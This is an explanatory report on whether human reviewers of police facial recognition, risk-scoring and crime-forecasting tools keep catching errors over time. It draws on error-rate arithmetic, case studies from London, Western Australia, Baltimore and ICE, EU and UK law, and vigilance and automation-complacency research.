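# Whether human oversight of police prediction and recognition tools stays meaningful over time

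## What police tools recommend and who reviews it

Police forces in many countries use software that suggests whose face appears in an image, which people are at risk of violence and where crime is likely to happen. Forces usually promise that a person will review each suggestion before anyone acts on it. It is unclear whether a reviewer who has worked with the tool for months or years can still spot its mistakes and stop other officers from acting on them.

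A suggestion of this kind is a recommendation, an output that a reviewer must judge before the police act. The reviewer may be a trained operator at a screen, an officer on the street or an investigator with a case file. Each sees different information and has different ways to deal with an error, so the first step is to establish who decides what.

### Live facial recognition

On a Monday in spring 2026, London's Metropolitan Police parked a camera van in Victoria, central London, and scanned the faces of people walking past. Within an hour, the system alerted an officer in the control van to a match, Reuters reported in *On London's streets, facial recognition tests the balance between security and liberty* (2026). Officers nearby approached a man, questioned him briefly and let him go. Police later said the alert concerned court-imposed restrictions, not an arrest warrant.

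Before anyone walked past that van, several people had made choices that shaped what the officer inside would see. A senior officer has to approve a deployment. In Western Australia, where police trialled a similar system in 2026, a superintendent or more senior officer must consider whether the use is proportionate, why the location is suitable and which categories of people to look for, according to the Western Australia Police Force's *Live Facial Recognition Technology*. Other officers compile the watchlist, a set of photographs of people the police want to find. London's covers about 17,000 people, and most of the pictures were taken in custody.

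The software then compares each passing face with the watchlist. If a face resembles one of the photographs closely enough, the software sends an officer an alert showing the camera image and the watchlist image. In the process described in the Home Office guide *Police use of facial recognition* (2025), the officer judges whether the two images show the same person. If they seem to, officers on the street decide whether to approach. After talking to the person, they decide what to do next, and an arrest needs reasonable grounds of its own. Under the Western Australian rule, an alert is not by itself grounds to arrest anyone or use any other police power.

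Several people often share these judgements, though one officer could make them all. The Western Australia Police Force's *Privacy Impact Assessment* (2025) lists operators who monitor the live feeds, "engagement officers" who adjudicate alerts, and supervisors above both. The officer on the street has a great advantage over the operator because the person is there and can give a name. London is moving some of the work away from the street. Officers remotely monitor the feed from its new cameras on lampposts and other street furniture while colleagues stay on the scene, according to Computer Weekly's *Met pushes ahead with major facial-recognition expansion*.

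Officers in South Wales and Gwent have a phone app for photographing people who cannot or will not give their names. The officer who takes the photograph also reviews the app's recommendation and acts on it. Number-plate readers work like live facial recognition, but for vehicles. A camera reads the plate, software looks for it on a list, and an officer decides whether to stop the car. The officer has to check that the camera read the plate correctly and that the list entry is still current, and even a correct reading does not identify the driver.

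### Thresholds and the two ways to be wrong

Facial recognition software turns each face into a numerical template and calculates a similarity score for each pair of templates. It does not work out who somebody is. POST, the UK Parliament's science and technology office, explains that police set a minimum score, called the threshold, on a scale from 0 to 1, and that some live systems use 0.6. A pair that scores below the threshold produces no alert.

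A recognition tool can make two kinds of error. It can link the wrong person to an image (a false match) or fail to flag someone on the list who walks past the camera (a missed match).

Changing the threshold trades one error for the other because the scores overlap. Two photographs of the same woman, taken ten years apart in different light, may score lower than photographs of two strangers who look alike. A higher threshold lets fewer strangers through but also excludes some of the poorer pictures of people the police are looking for, and a lower one does the reverse. Only better images or a better algorithm can reduce both errors at once. The police choose the threshold, so somebody has already decided which errors to prefer before a reviewer sees an alert.

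In 2023 the National Physical Laboratory, an independent testing body, tested the facial recognition algorithm that police in London and South Wales use. At the forces' own settings, the software had an 89% chance of recognising a person on the watchlist. With a watchlist of 10,000 images, the chance of wrongly flagging a passer-by was at worst 1 in 6,000. These are test results, and the Parliamentary Office of Science and Technology (POST) lists crowds, partly covered faces and poor images among the factors that affect accuracy in the field.

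An officer reviewing the results can reject a false match but can't recover a missed one, because the tool never shows it to them.

### What counts as an error rate

The error rate in Western Australia's trial depends heavily on the denominator. The Western Australia Police Force ran 100 deployments at 43 locations between 22 June and 31 October 2026. By its own count, the cameras scanned 1,380,882 faces and generated 292 alerts, of which 9 were incorrect. The force publishes an error rate of 0.00065%, which is the share of faces scanned that led to an incorrect alert. As a share of alerts, the error rate is about 3.1%.

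That is 9 errors divided by the 1.38 million faces scanned, or about one error per 153,000 faces. It is a fair measure of how likely the system is to mistakenly pick out an ordinary passer-by, but it has very little to do with the reviewer's job. Officers review only the 292 alerts, and 9 out of 292 is 3.1%, or about one alert in 32.

Both numbers are correct, and the second is nearly 5,000 times the first. The second is also less certain because it is based on only nine incorrect alerts, and its 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 1.5% to 6%. After three months, the force had reported 905,117 faces and 209 alerts, of which 8 (3.8%) were incorrect, as Qazinform relayed in *Facial recognition trial leads to 79 arrests in Western Australia*. Only one of the next 83 alerts was wrong, but these counts are too small to show an improvement.

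The share of alerts that are wrong also depends on who is in the crowd. At the Perth Royal Show, the cameras scanned 223,749 faces and produced 15 alerts, a much lower rate than in the rest of the trial, presumably because few people on the list attended. If the software made false matches there at its average rate for the whole trial, one or two of those 15 alerts, or about 10%, would have been wrong. Alerts at the show would then have been wrong three times as often, with the same software and threshold, because there were fewer wanted people to find.

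The published figures omit two things that matter for judging the reviewers: the number of missed matches, which would require knowing which people on the list walked past unnoticed, and how often an officer rejected a false match by looking at the screen. Police Commissioner Col Blanch said that officers spoke to every person the system wrongly flagged and arrested none of them, according to UA.News' *Western Australia Police scanned 1.38 million faces in trial*. On his account, officers caught the errors by talking to people in the street. Either the comparison on screen caught none of the nine errors, or the force left errors caught at that stage out of its count.

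### Searching for an unknown face

Live facial recognition helps police find someone they already have a reason to look for, while a retrospective search often gives them their first suspect in a case. Eurasia Review's opinion piece *A Face Match Is Not An Arrest Warrant* argues that the two uses therefore need different evidence before police act. Officers have to confirm a wanted person's identity, but for a newly named suspect they have to find out whether that person had anything to do with the crime.

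The search begins when an investigator picks out a face from footage, such as a shop camera or doorbell recording, and sends it to a trained operator, who chooses where to search. Biometric Update reports in *ICO flags urgent oversight gaps in Met Police retrospective facial recognition* that staff in London told the data protection regulator they try the force's own image system first and use the Police National Database only if that finds no match. The national database holds more than 16.5 million facial records. The software returns a candidate list, ranking the most similar faces, and the operator decides whether any of them is the person in the footage.

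If the operator thinks the images show the same person, the match goes to the investigating officer, who looks at them again, considers the other evidence and decides whether to arrest. This second look checks the operator's judgement but adds no new evidence, since both people are looking at the same two pictures. The decision should depend on corroboration, meaning evidence linking the person to the offence that the police obtained independently of the tool. Investigators are supposed to have it, although HMICFRS's *Police forces and the National Crime Agency must improve oversight* reports that some less experienced investigators did not always understand this.

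New Statesman's *Who polices policing AI?* (2026) reports that one such search led officers to arrest Alvi Choudhury, a 26-year-old from Southampton, at his home. Thames Valley Police's software had matched him to footage of a burglary in Milton Keynes, 100 miles away. Choudhury said he had never been to the city. If the force followed the national procedure, at least two people had reviewed and accepted the match before the arrest.

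Unlike a live reviewer, an operator has to reject most of the faces the software suggests. In Western Australia, an officer who accepted every live alert without looking would have been right about 97% of the time. If an operator's list shows twenty different people, at least nineteen are wrong, and all twenty are wrong if the offender has never been in custody. Each wrong face is on the list because it resembles the person in the footage. The National Physical Laboratory found that the national database search returned the correct person in 99% of searches at police settings, but only when that person was in the database, which the operator does not know.

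A reviewer checking alerts may be tempted to approve the next one because many earlier ones were correct, while a reviewer checking a candidate list may be tempted to choose the closest match when none of the faces is the right person. POST also cites 2025 tests in which a commonly used retrospective algorithm produced more false matches for Black and Asian faces.

Fingerprint searches work the same way. Software ranks stored prints by their similarity to a mark from a crime scene, and a trained examiner compares the candidates with the mark and decides whether any match.

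### Risk scores and crime forecasts

Predictive tools involve people at different points in the process. Spain's police, for example, assess the risk of repeated domestic violence roughly as follows. When a woman reports that her former partner has threatened her, an officer asks about earlier violence, weapons and so on, and enters the answers. Software combines them into a score or a risk level, which the officer accepts or changes. The officer or a supervisor then decides what protection she gets and when to assess her again. The officer who reviews the result also supplied the answers behind it, and a careless answer produces a wrong score that looks consistent with the file.

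A reviewer's mistake can also be dangerous because it leads police to do too little. If a reviewer wrongly accepts a low risk score, there may be no sign of trouble until somebody gets hurt. A wrongly accepted face match is easier to notice, because an innocent person who is stopped or arrested as a result will probably complain.

Place-based forecasting software divides a city into small areas, uses records of past offences to estimate where crime is most likely during the coming shift, and marks the highest-ranked areas on a map. An analyst or supervisor decides which of them go into the briefing, a sergeant assigns patrols, and the officers decide whether to go and what to do when they get there. The forecast does not identify individuals. Stopping someone is a separate decision, which the officer has to justify on other grounds.

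Mistakes are also harder to identify in risk forecasts than in face matches. An officer can often settle a doubtful face match in a minute by checking an identity document. But a single outcome can't show whether a forecast of a 10% risk was right, and protection or patrols may prevent the event the tool predicted. A reviewer of risk scores may therefore go for years without finding out which ones were mistaken, while a reviewer of face matches could in principle learn from each mistake.

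### How many recommendations there are

Live facial recognition in England and Wales is the best-documented example of growth. *Biometrics* (Parallel Parliament, 2026) records a minister telling Parliament in January 2026 that the Home Office holds no data on how many people live systems scan, but the consultancy Leapwise has collected figures from the forces. The figures total 613 deployments and 13.3 million faces scanned from 2015 to late September 2025, with 463 of those deployments in 2024 and 2025 (Jacques, 2025, *Report calls for national police LFR coordination capability*). Thirteen of the 43 forces had used the technology by March 2026, and the government plans to buy 40 more vans to extend it to all 43.

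Retrospective searches of the national database have also grown, from 138,720 in 2023 to 252,798 in 2024, according to Liberty Investigates' *Live facial recognition cameras may become ‘commonplace’ as police use soars*. Biometric Update's *UK police don’t know how much retrospective facial recognition helps* reports that the annual figure has since passed 300,000. Two forces made over 25,000 requests in the year to March 2026, while several made fewer than a thousand. The same article mentions a Home Office survey of 779 database users, 13% of those eligible, which implies about 6,000 users. That would average roughly one search a week per user, but given the differences between forces, some operators must run searches all day and others hardly ever.

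London's live cameras produced 2,077 alerts in 2024–25, ten of them false. Even if the other forces together produced several times as many, candidate lists would still far outnumber live alerts. Protests focus on the camera vans, but most of the human judgement in British facial recognition happens at an operator's desk, out of public view.

Facial recognition software still accounts for only a minority of the suspect images that London's police identify. In the year to March 2025, the Metropolitan Police received 17,760 images of unidentified suspects and identified 10,431, 2,126 of them with the software. Mike Neville, a former detective in the force, obtained these figures through a freedom of information request, though he is not a neutral source. He founded the force's unit of officers with exceptional memories for faces and thinks the force spends too much on technology.

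New York's police ran about 26,000 facial recognition analyses in 2025, according to Biometric Update's *NYPD facial recognition oversight gaps exposed after 26,000 searches*. That is less than a tenth of the British total. New York's written rules require a stricter review, in which a second examiner must check each candidate and a supervisor must approve it before an investigator receives the name.

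## When a reviewer has real authority over a recommendation

New York's two examiners and their supervisor can each reject a face, but that doesn't mean any of them would notice if the software had picked out the wrong man. They might have only the same blurry picture the software had, or forty other searches waiting, or a boss who dislikes delay. Effective authority is a reviewer's actual ability to find wrong recommendations and stop action on them, which a force doesn't create just by granting the formal right to do so.

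### Five conditions and one result

*Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), a briefing from the European Data Protection Supervisor, takes four conditions for effective oversight from a study by Sterz and colleagues. The reviewer needs a means of intervening, the information to judge the output, the agency to override it, and intentions that fit the job. Police work calls for a slightly different division, into five conditions, because an officer can be free to override a tool and still suffer for doing so. Any one of the five can fail while the others hold.

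First, a reviewer needs independent information, meaning something that did not come from the tool, to check the recommendation against. An officer on the street has the person's own answers, but an investigator who has only the operator's two pictures has no such information.

Many policies try to meet this need by having the software explain its recommendations. Ben Green (2022), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, surveyed 41 laws, guidance documents and manuals, and found that those calling for "meaningful" oversight also tend to call for reviewers to understand how the algorithm works. The evidence that explanations help is poor. The EDPS describes an experiment in which 220 clinicians chose antidepressants for imaginary patients. When the software recommended the wrong drug and added a short, easily understood explanation, the clinicians made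 significantly worse choices. An explanation comes from the same source as the error, so it can make a bad recommendation more persuasive.

Competence is the second condition. The Basque Country uses a scale called EPV-R to estimate the risk of severe violence by a partner. Police officers and judges were entitled to disagree with its scores, but according to the EDPS they often lacked the training to interpret them, and some followed them uncritically.

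Reviewers also need time, and how much depends on the question they are answering. The EDPS points out that a reviewer can confirm at a glance that a photograph shows a person driving, but needs longer to decide whether the driver is breaking the law. Similarly, a facial recognition operator looking at two faces on a screen can decide whether they are alike more quickly than whether they belong to the same person.

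The fourth condition is the power to stop the action. In 2020 England's exams regulator used an algorithm to standardise school grades, and about 40% of students received lower grades than their teachers had predicted. An external advisory group oversaw the process, but it had no power to change how the regulator applied the algorithm.

Finally, reviewers must not be penalised for overriding the tool. Between 2014 and 2019, Polish job centres used software that sorted unemployed people into three categories, which determined how much help they got. Advisers could change the category, but some local managers discouraged or prohibited changes because they feared scrutiny from above. The condition can fail even without such pressure from managers, because an officer who overrides a correct recommendation is held responsible for the mistake but can blame the software after accepting a wrong one.

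These conditions explain why review succeeds or fails, but people who have everything they need may still be bad at the task. The EDPS also reports experiments by the European Commission's research centre with 1,400 professionals in recruitment and lending. Some received recommendations from a system designed to reduce bias, and others from a system that was not. The professionals were no more likely to follow the fair recommendations than the unfair ones.

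So the definition also needs to include a result, an adequate error detection rate, which is the share of wrong recommendations that reviewers reject. The rate of wrongful overrides must also be tolerable, because a reviewer who rejects every recommendation detects every error but makes the tool useless. How high the detection rate must be depends on what happens next. A rate that is good enough when police will question someone in the street may be far too low when they will arrest someone at home.

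A reviewer can sign a form or be present in the process without having real authority over the recommendation. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that having a person oversee software agents, which are programs that carry out tasks in many steps, does not make the oversight reliable. This applies equally to police operators. Agreement with the tool is a more tempting measure of authority than a signature or a person's presence, because police computers record it automatically.

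### Why the agreement rate cannot settle the matter

Suppose a share *e* of a tool's recommendations are wrong. The reviewer rejects a share *d* of the wrong ones (the error detection rate) and a share *f* of the correct ones (the wrongful override rate). There are only two ways to disagree with the tool. Rejected errors make up *ed* of all recommendations, and rejected correct answers make up (1 − *e*)*f*. Whatever is left is agreement:

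agreement = 1 − *ed* − (1 − *e*)*f*

Take 1,000 recommendations with an error rate of 5%, so that 50 are wrong and 950 are correct. Five very different reviewers would produce these records:

| Reviewer | Wrong recommendations rejected (of 50) | Correct ones rejected (of 950) | Agreement | Errors accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect (*d* = 100%, *f* = 0) | 50 | 0 | 95% | 0 |
| Good but fallible (*d* = 80%, *f* = 1%) | 40 | 9.5 | 95% | 10 |
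| Overrides 5% at random (*d* = *f* = 5%) | 2.5 | 47.5 | 95% | 47.5 |
| Overrides only correct ones (*d* = 0, *f* = 5.3%) | 0 | 50 | 95% | 50 |
| Accepts everything (*d* = *f* = 0) | 0 | 0 | 100% | 50 |

The first four agree with the tool equally often, but one of them stops every error and another stops none. With a tool error rate of 5% and agreement of 95%, *d* can take any value from 0 to 100%, so the agreement rate gives no information about it. The roughly 95% acceptance rate for Spanish risk scores therefore can't show by itself how well the officers reviewing them catch errors.

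If the tool's error rate, *e*, is known, the agreement rate limits the share of errors, *d*, that a reviewer can have caught. A reviewer can't have rejected more errors than the total number of rejections, so *d* is at most (1 − agreement) / *e*. If the tool is wrong 5% of the time and the reviewer agrees 99% of the time, the reviewer has caught at most one error in five. A high agreement rate can therefore prove that review is bad, but no agreement rate can prove that it is good. Police seldom know *e*, because measuring it means checking whether recommendations that everyone has already accepted were correct.

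The trend in agreement is even more misleading. If reviewers' agreement with the tool rises from 95% to 98% over two years, the reviewers may have made no mistakes throughout while a better algorithm cut the error rate from 5% to 2%. Or the tool may still have a 5% error rate, while reviewers who used to catch every error now catch 40% of them. Distinguishing between these explanations requires cases with a known answer, such as seeded tests, which a supervisor slips into a reviewer's ordinary work.

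Officials and critics both use reviewers' agreement with a tool as evidence. Police in Durham, in northern England, introduced a tool called HART in 2017 to sort suspects by their risk of reoffending. The EDPS describes it as a classic case of automation bias because officers frequently followed the scores. Without some idea of how often the scores were wrong, frequent agreement can't show that officers trusted HART too much, though they may well have.

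Regulators have made a similar mistake in the other direction. Green found guidance from European data protection authorities and the UK's Information Commissioner warning that if people agree with an algorithm too often, the law should treat its decisions as fully automated. Frequent agreement is a reasonable cause for suspicion, but it is useless as a test because an inattentive operator could pass by rejecting every twentieth recommendation.

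### Three hard cases

On the evening of 20 October 2025, armed police drew their guns on Taki Allen, a student at Kenwood High School in Baltimore County, Maryland, who had been holding a bag of crisps. Omnilert, software that searches images from the county's school cameras for weapons, had flagged him. The human reviewers judged the alert correctly, although the case looks like a failure of review.

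Baltimore County Public Schools' *October 28, 2025 Staff and Community Update* (2025) reports that the alert went out at 7:04 pm. By 7:06, two school safety officials and a facilitator from the county police had reviewed and cancelled it. At 7:17 the principal, who had also received the alert, reported it to the school's police officer, who called the local precinct because it was after hours. The first officer arrived at 7:23, about seventeen minutes after the cancellation, in response to a report of a suspicious person with a weapon.

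The principal had not seen the cancellation. The Baltimore Banner reported that a state inspector general concluded that a phone user who zoomed in on the student's hand could miss the text message cancelling the alert. Fifteen people received the notification, ten of them in the police department. The inspector general also found that, contrary to the popular account, the software had reacted to the position and angle of the student's hand and not to the bag. A company spokesperson had blamed the lighting on the bag.

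The three reviewers did well on most of the conditions. They could see the image, they had training, and they needed no more than two minutes. They also had formal power to stop the response, because the school system's procedure calls for no further action after an alert is cancelled. But the software had also sent the raw alert to other people "for awareness", and any of them could call for a response. A reviewer has the power to stop an action only if every route from the recommendation to the action passes through the review, or if the cancellation reaches everyone who received the alert.

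The same case shows that how often reviewers agree with a tool is a poor measure of their authority. Omnilert has sent thousands of alerts since the county bought it in 2023, and fewer than 1% required a call to the police. Staff cancel nearly every alert, so they are hardly rubber-stamping the tool's output. Yet one cancelled alert ended with guns pointed at a teenager. Effective authority requires a high error detection rate, but detecting errors helps little if a rejection doesn't stop the action.

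The phone app Mobile Fortify has the opposite problem. US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) officers point it at someone's face to learn the person's name and immigration status. Staff were told in a leaked email to use it on people whose identity they did not know, according to the Immigration Policy Tracking Project. The reviewer is the officer on the street, who can get independent information by questioning the person and examining documents.

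ICE appears to have told its officers that they need not use their authority to overrule its recognition app. Bennie Thompson, the senior Democrat on the House Homeland Security Committee, said ICE officials described an apparent match as a "definitive" determination of a person's status. According to Thompson, whom Common Dreams quoted, an officer "may ignore evidence of American citizenship", including a birth certificate, if the app identifies the person as an alien.

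This is Thompson's account of what officials told lawmakers. Because "may" is weaker than "must", an officer could presumably still accept the birth certificate. But that officer would be overruling a result the agency calls definitive, and would have to answer for it if the app turned out to be right. An officer who follows the app has the agency's backing. Officers therefore keep the information and the formal power to decide, but lose most of their reason to use them.

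404 Media's *ICE's Facial Recognition App Misidentified a Woman. Twice* describes testimony from an official at Customs and Border Protection (ICE's sister agency) about a raid in Oregon. According to the testimony, the app returned two different names for the same detained woman, both incorrect. The contradiction was enough to show that at least one result was false, even without a birth certificate. One incident doesn't give an error rate, but it is enough to disprove the claim that a match is conclusive.

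A third-party copy of the 2025 AI inventory of DHS, ICE's parent department, lists other safeguards for the app as in progress: its impact assessment, operator training, fail-safe and appeal process. According to FedScoop, US federal policy requires safeguards of these kinds for "high-impact" AI, meaning AI that can serve as a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect rights or safety. DHS has since revised the inventory, so the status of these safeguards may have changed.

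People can't decline ICE's facial recognition scan, according to 404 Media's *You Can't Refuse To Be Scanned by ICE's Facial Recognition App*. Cox (2026) reported in *ICE’s Plan to Let Cops Around the Country Scan Faces* that ICE plans to give a facial recognition app for checking immigration status to other agencies, potentially more than a thousand of them.

Suppose that a tool is always right and its reviewer always agrees. Nobody is harmed, and the reviewer's record contains no mistakes. But the reviewer's error detection rate is undefined, because there were no errors to detect. The record would look the same whether the reviewer was an expert who checked every case or someone who clicked "accept" without looking.

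Effective authority depends on what the reviewer would have done if the tool had been wrong, so decisions made when the tool is right don't test it. No police tool is always right, but a reviewer can easily go a while without seeing an error. If about 3% of alerts are wrong, as in Western Australia's trial, an operator who reviews 50 has roughly a one-in-five chance of seeing no errors, and those 50 decisions would then give no evidence of how the operator would handle a wrong alert.

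### What European and British law requires

Article 14 of the EU AI Act, adopted in 2024, places duties mostly on the makers of "high-risk" systems, who must design them so that people can effectively oversee their use. These systems include most of those that identify people from a distance by their faces, and AI that police use to assess someone's risk of offending or becoming a victim. Overseers must be able to understand the system's capacities and limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse it, and stop the system.

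They must also be able to "remain aware" of automation bias, which the Act describes as a possible tendency to rely too much on the system's output. This is a modest requirement, and Green cites research in which automation bias persisted even after people were trained and explicitly told to verify the machine's answers.

Article 26 separately requires organisations that use the systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to give them support. Of the five conditions, the two articles cover competence and the power to override well. Their provisions on information mainly concern the system itself, with no general requirement for independent evidence about the case. Neither article mentions how much time a reviewer should have or protects a reviewer who overrides a recommendation, unless "support" and "authority" are read to include these.

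Article 14 goes further for remote biometric identification. Nobody may act on an identification unless at least two competent people have separately verified and confirmed it. If each reviewer catches 60% of false matches and their mistakes are independent, only 16% get past both (0.4 × 0.4). If the second reviewer trusts the first instead of checking separately, 40% get through, the same as with one reviewer. Two people looking at the same poor photograph will probably make some of the same mistakes, which would put the true figure between 16% and 40%.

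The Act lets governments remove the two-person check in law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum, where it might matter most, if EU or national law treats the check as disproportionate. Police could therefore be working under the general duties alone. An amending law that came into force in July 2026 postponed those duties for this group of systems until 2 December 2027.

Britain's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 regulates decisions rather than the tools used to make them. Under its rules for police processing, a decision is based solely on automated processing if "there is no meaningful human involvement in the taking of the decision". If such a decision has an adverse legal effect on someone, or a similarly significant adverse effect, the force must tell the person and let them contest it and obtain human intervention. The force may not base such a decision on sensitive data,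 such as biometric data that identify a person, without explicit consent or a law that requires or authorises the decision.

Forces can withhold the safeguards for reasons such as protecting an investigation. A person must then reconsider the decision as soon as reasonably practicable, and their involvement must be meaningful.

The statute doesn't define how much involvement is meaningful. Forces must consider, among other things, to what extent they reached the decision through profiling, and ministers can specify by regulation what does or doesn't count as meaningful. Green had criticized the same gap in the earlier policies he surveyed, which treated rubber-stamping as insufficient but gave no standard for deciding what was sufficient.

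The British test can be read as requiring that review still works after three years. It applies to each decision, so an operator whose checks have become a reflex is no longer meaningfully involved, and the decisions that rest on those checks become automated in law even though the operator's formal role has not changed. But the Act does not require forces to measure how many wrong recommendations their reviewers catch, and without that measurement neither the force nor the person it arrests is likely to know that the review has stopped being meaningful.

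The European Act has stronger requirements about performance over time, but they apply to the machine. High-risk systems must remain consistently accurate throughout their life cycle, their makers must monitor them after sale, and police forces must monitor their operation. The Act does not similarly require anyone to show that reviewers still detect errors at the same rate. A lawyer could reasonably argue that oversight which no longer catches errors is not "effective" in the sense of Article 14, but the text gives no number or test by which a court could decide.

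### Is weak review better than none?

Green thinks rules of this kind do harm. Most of the research he reviews suggests that people can't reliably do what oversight policies expect of them, because they accept bad recommendations and reject good ones. But he argues that the promise of oversight still reassures the public and lawmakers, so governments adopt tools they could not otherwise have defended.

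Green finds the pattern in *State v. Loomis*, a 2016 case in which Wisconsin's Supreme Court allowed judges to consult a risk assessment called COMPAS when sentencing, provided that they kept their discretion. The court upheld Eric Loomis's sentence partly because the judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green objects that the tool is pointless if it is never allowed to change a decision, and that if it does change decisions, the judge's freedom to ignore it is not enough to justify using it.

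More recently, according to Just Security, DHS classified some of its AI tools as not affecting people's rights because a human reviews the output, although that output may feed into an investigation or prosecution. Under the department's reasoning, having a reviewer was enough, regardless of how good the reviewer was.

Oversight also shifts blame onto the officers who use the tool. After Detroit police arrested a man based on a false match, the companies behind the system blamed the officers, and the police chief said the investigation had failed, not facial recognition. Green accepts that the officers could have investigated properly, but he objects that the people who chose the tool and decided how officers would use it escaped responsibility for those choices.

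But even a mediocre reviewer can catch some errors. In the earlier example of 1,000 recommendations with 50 errors, a reviewer who detects 40% of the errors and wrongly overrides nothing prevents 20 mistakes that would occur without review. Green himself rejects simply removing human oversight, and he cites an evaluation of a child-welfare tool in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, in which staff overrode many of the algorithm's errors.

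The reply holds only if wrongful overrides are rare or do little harm. The reviewer in the table who rejects 5% at random catches two or three errors but also rejects 47 or 48 correct recommendations. In a face search, those wrongful rejections mean lost leads. In domestic violence work, lowering a correct high score could leave a woman without protection, so a bad reviewer could be worse than no reviewer.

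Green's main point holds even if a reviewer does some good, because he and his critics are comparing different things. Weak review is usually better than no review when a force already uses a tool and will keep using it. But a force deciding whether to buy a tool may have the option of not using one at all. If the tool is approved because review was promised, that promise also leads to the 30 errors that the 40% reviewer misses, and the force has to weigh them against whatever good the tool does. The 20 errors that the reviewer catches would not have occurred without the tool either.

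Some critics of facial recognition and predictive policing oppose them as surveillance, and would be more worried by a perfectly accurate system with a perfect reviewer. Green agrees that better oversight could make such systems harder to resist. Improving the review doesn't answer this objection, which is about what the police should be allowed to do.

For the rest, Green would put the burden of proof on the agency. Before adopting a tool, the agency should show that the tool suits the decision and is accurate enough, and that people can actually oversee it. Researchers would test the combination of person and tool in a laboratory, first with members of the public and then with the professionals who would use it. The agency would also need public approval before going ahead. Green wants agencies to keep monitoring how people use the tool after they adopt it, because there is evidence that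 judges' use of algorithms can shift over time.

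## How monitoring declines in cockpits and control rooms

Since the Second World War, psychologists have studied people who monitor machines, first radar operators and later pilots and control-room staff. Their findings are the main reason to expect a police reviewer to get worse over time.

Vigilance decrement and automation complacency are different problems that tend to get confused. In a vigilance decrement, people get worse at detecting rare signals the longer they keep watch. A radar operator might spot faint blips in the first half hour and miss them in the second, even without relying on a trusted machine. Automation complacency means checking a machine less than its possible failures warrant, usually because it has been reliable and other tasks compete for attention. A pilot who no longer looks at the fuel gauges because the computer has always managed the fuel is complacent, even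 if the pilot is well rested and only ten minutes into a flight.

### Mackworth's clock

British radar operators on wartime anti-submarine patrols missed more targets as their watches went on, and the Royal Air Force wanted to know how long a person could usefully watch a screen. To study this, the Cambridge psychologist Norman Mackworth replaced the radar display with a blank clock face whose single pointer jumped forward once a second. Observers had to press a key whenever the pointer jumped twice the usual distance. During the two-hour watch, this happened twelve times in each half hour, at irregular intervals, or about once in every 150 jumps.

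Mackworth reported in *The Breakdown of Vigilance During Prolonged Visual Search* (1948) that observers missed about 16% of the double jumps in the first half hour and about 26% in the second. After that they got only slightly worse, missing about 28% in the last half hour. Observers who alternated half an hour of watching with half an hour of rest didn't decline, which suggests that the decline reverses quickly with rest.

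Detections can fall during a watch even when people's ability to notice signals doesn't, because someone who learns that signals are rare may want to be surer before pressing the key. To tell whether ability has fallen, an experimenter also has to count how often people press the key when nothing has happened.

Researchers still disagree about why monitoring declines. One account is that sustained attention takes effort and uses up a limited capacity faster than the observer can restore it. *Autopilot, Mind Wandering, and the Out of the Loop Performance Problem* (Gouraud, Delorme and Berberian, 2017) cites several studies that support this account by showing that people find monitoring stressful and demanding. A rival account is underload, in which attention drops because the observer has too little to do. If the first account is right, a more demanding monitoring task should tire people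 sooner, whereas under the second it should keep them more alert.

Others think people's minds wander to something more interesting, which experimenters can at least ask them about. In *Out of the Loop, in Your Bubble*, Gouraud, Delorme and Berberian (2018) had sixteen volunteers from the French aerospace laboratory ONERA supervise an autopilot that steered a drone around obstacles. Each volunteer did two 50-minute sessions on separate days. In one, the autopilot turned the wrong way at 7% of the obstacles it had to avoid, and in the other at 40%. Every two minutes or so, the volunteers answered questions on a second screen about what they had just been thinking.

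The share of answers about something unrelated to the task, such as a memory or the volunteer's last meal, rose from 30% in the first ten minutes to 47% in the last ten. Another third of the late answers concerned the task only indirectly, for example how well the volunteer was doing, so at most a fifth were about the obstacles.

The researchers had expected minds to wander more when the autopilot was reliable, because they thought trust would let people relax. They found no such effect, although the volunteers did trust the less reliable autopilot less. Sixteen people are too few to rule out a modest difference. Still, the result is a reason not to treat mind wandering as the same thing as complacency, since it increased with time on the task but did not detectably change with the autopilot's reliability.

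Length of watch may be the wrong thing to measure. Ficarella, Maille and colleagues (2026), in *Distinct oculomotor signatures for task disengagement and reduction in vigilance*, tried to separate the effects of watching for a long time from those of having nothing to do for a while. Twelve people spent about 90 minutes judging an autopilot's changes to speed, heading, altitude and flaps, with gaps of 8 to 92 seconds between changes. They reacted more slowly after longer gaps. They looked around the display less both late in the session and during long waits, but other measures, such as blinks and how wide their eyes were open, differed between the two states. The experiment was small, but it suggests that a minute and a half with nothing to do can slow a person's reactions even near the start of a shift.

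### Complacency in a flight simulator

Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) produced the first experimental evidence of complacency. They had non-pilots do three tasks at once in a simple flight simulator: keep a target centred with a joystick, manage the fuel, and watch the engine gauges for faults. When people did all three tasks by hand, they caught more than 70% of the gauge faults.

Then the researchers automated the gauges. The automation usually corrected faults, but when it failed to, the participant had to notice and step in. For some participants, its reliability stayed constant, at either 14 or 9 faults corrected out of every 16. For others, it switched between those two levels every ten minutes.

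The participants with the changing automation caught about 82% of its failures, and those with the constant automation caught about 33%, less than half the rate people achieved by hand. The gap opened after about 20 minutes.

The participants who missed failures were also busy with the joystick and the fuel. When the researchers ran a version in which watching the gauges was the only job, people detected the failures very efficiently, whether or not the automation's reliability was constant. Boredom therefore can't explain the original result, despite its resemblance to Mackworth's finding, because the people who only watched gauges had the duller job.

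One weakness of the experiment is that the automation failed so often. It missed two faults every ten minutes at its better setting and seven at its worse. Gouraud and colleagues mention real systems that fail once in ten million hours of use. An operator working 2,000 hours a year would see one such failure every 5,000 years.

Molloy and Parasuraman came closer to real conditions in *Monitoring an Automated System for a Single Failure* (1996), where the automation failed once in a 30-minute session. One group watched a simple display, another watched a complex one, and a third watched the complex display while doing other tasks. In the groups with the simple display or several tasks, more people noticed the failure when it came in the first ten minutes than in the last ten. The group that only watched the complex display did as well late in the session as early.

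That pattern is hard to explain with a single cause. If fatigue from watching were the only cause, the complex display should have tired people at least as fast as the simple one. Perhaps the simple display gave people too little to think about, while the extra tasks drew their attention away from the complex one. The experiment can't confirm this, and its detection rates are rough because each participant contributed only one hit or miss.

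### Where the attention goes

In their 2010 review of this research, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, Parasuraman and Manzey explained complacency in terms of how people divide their attention. An operator with several tasks has to neglect something. Manual tasks visibly go wrong when neglected, while the automated task usually keeps working, so attention drifts towards the manual work. If the automation then fails, the operator notices late or not at all.

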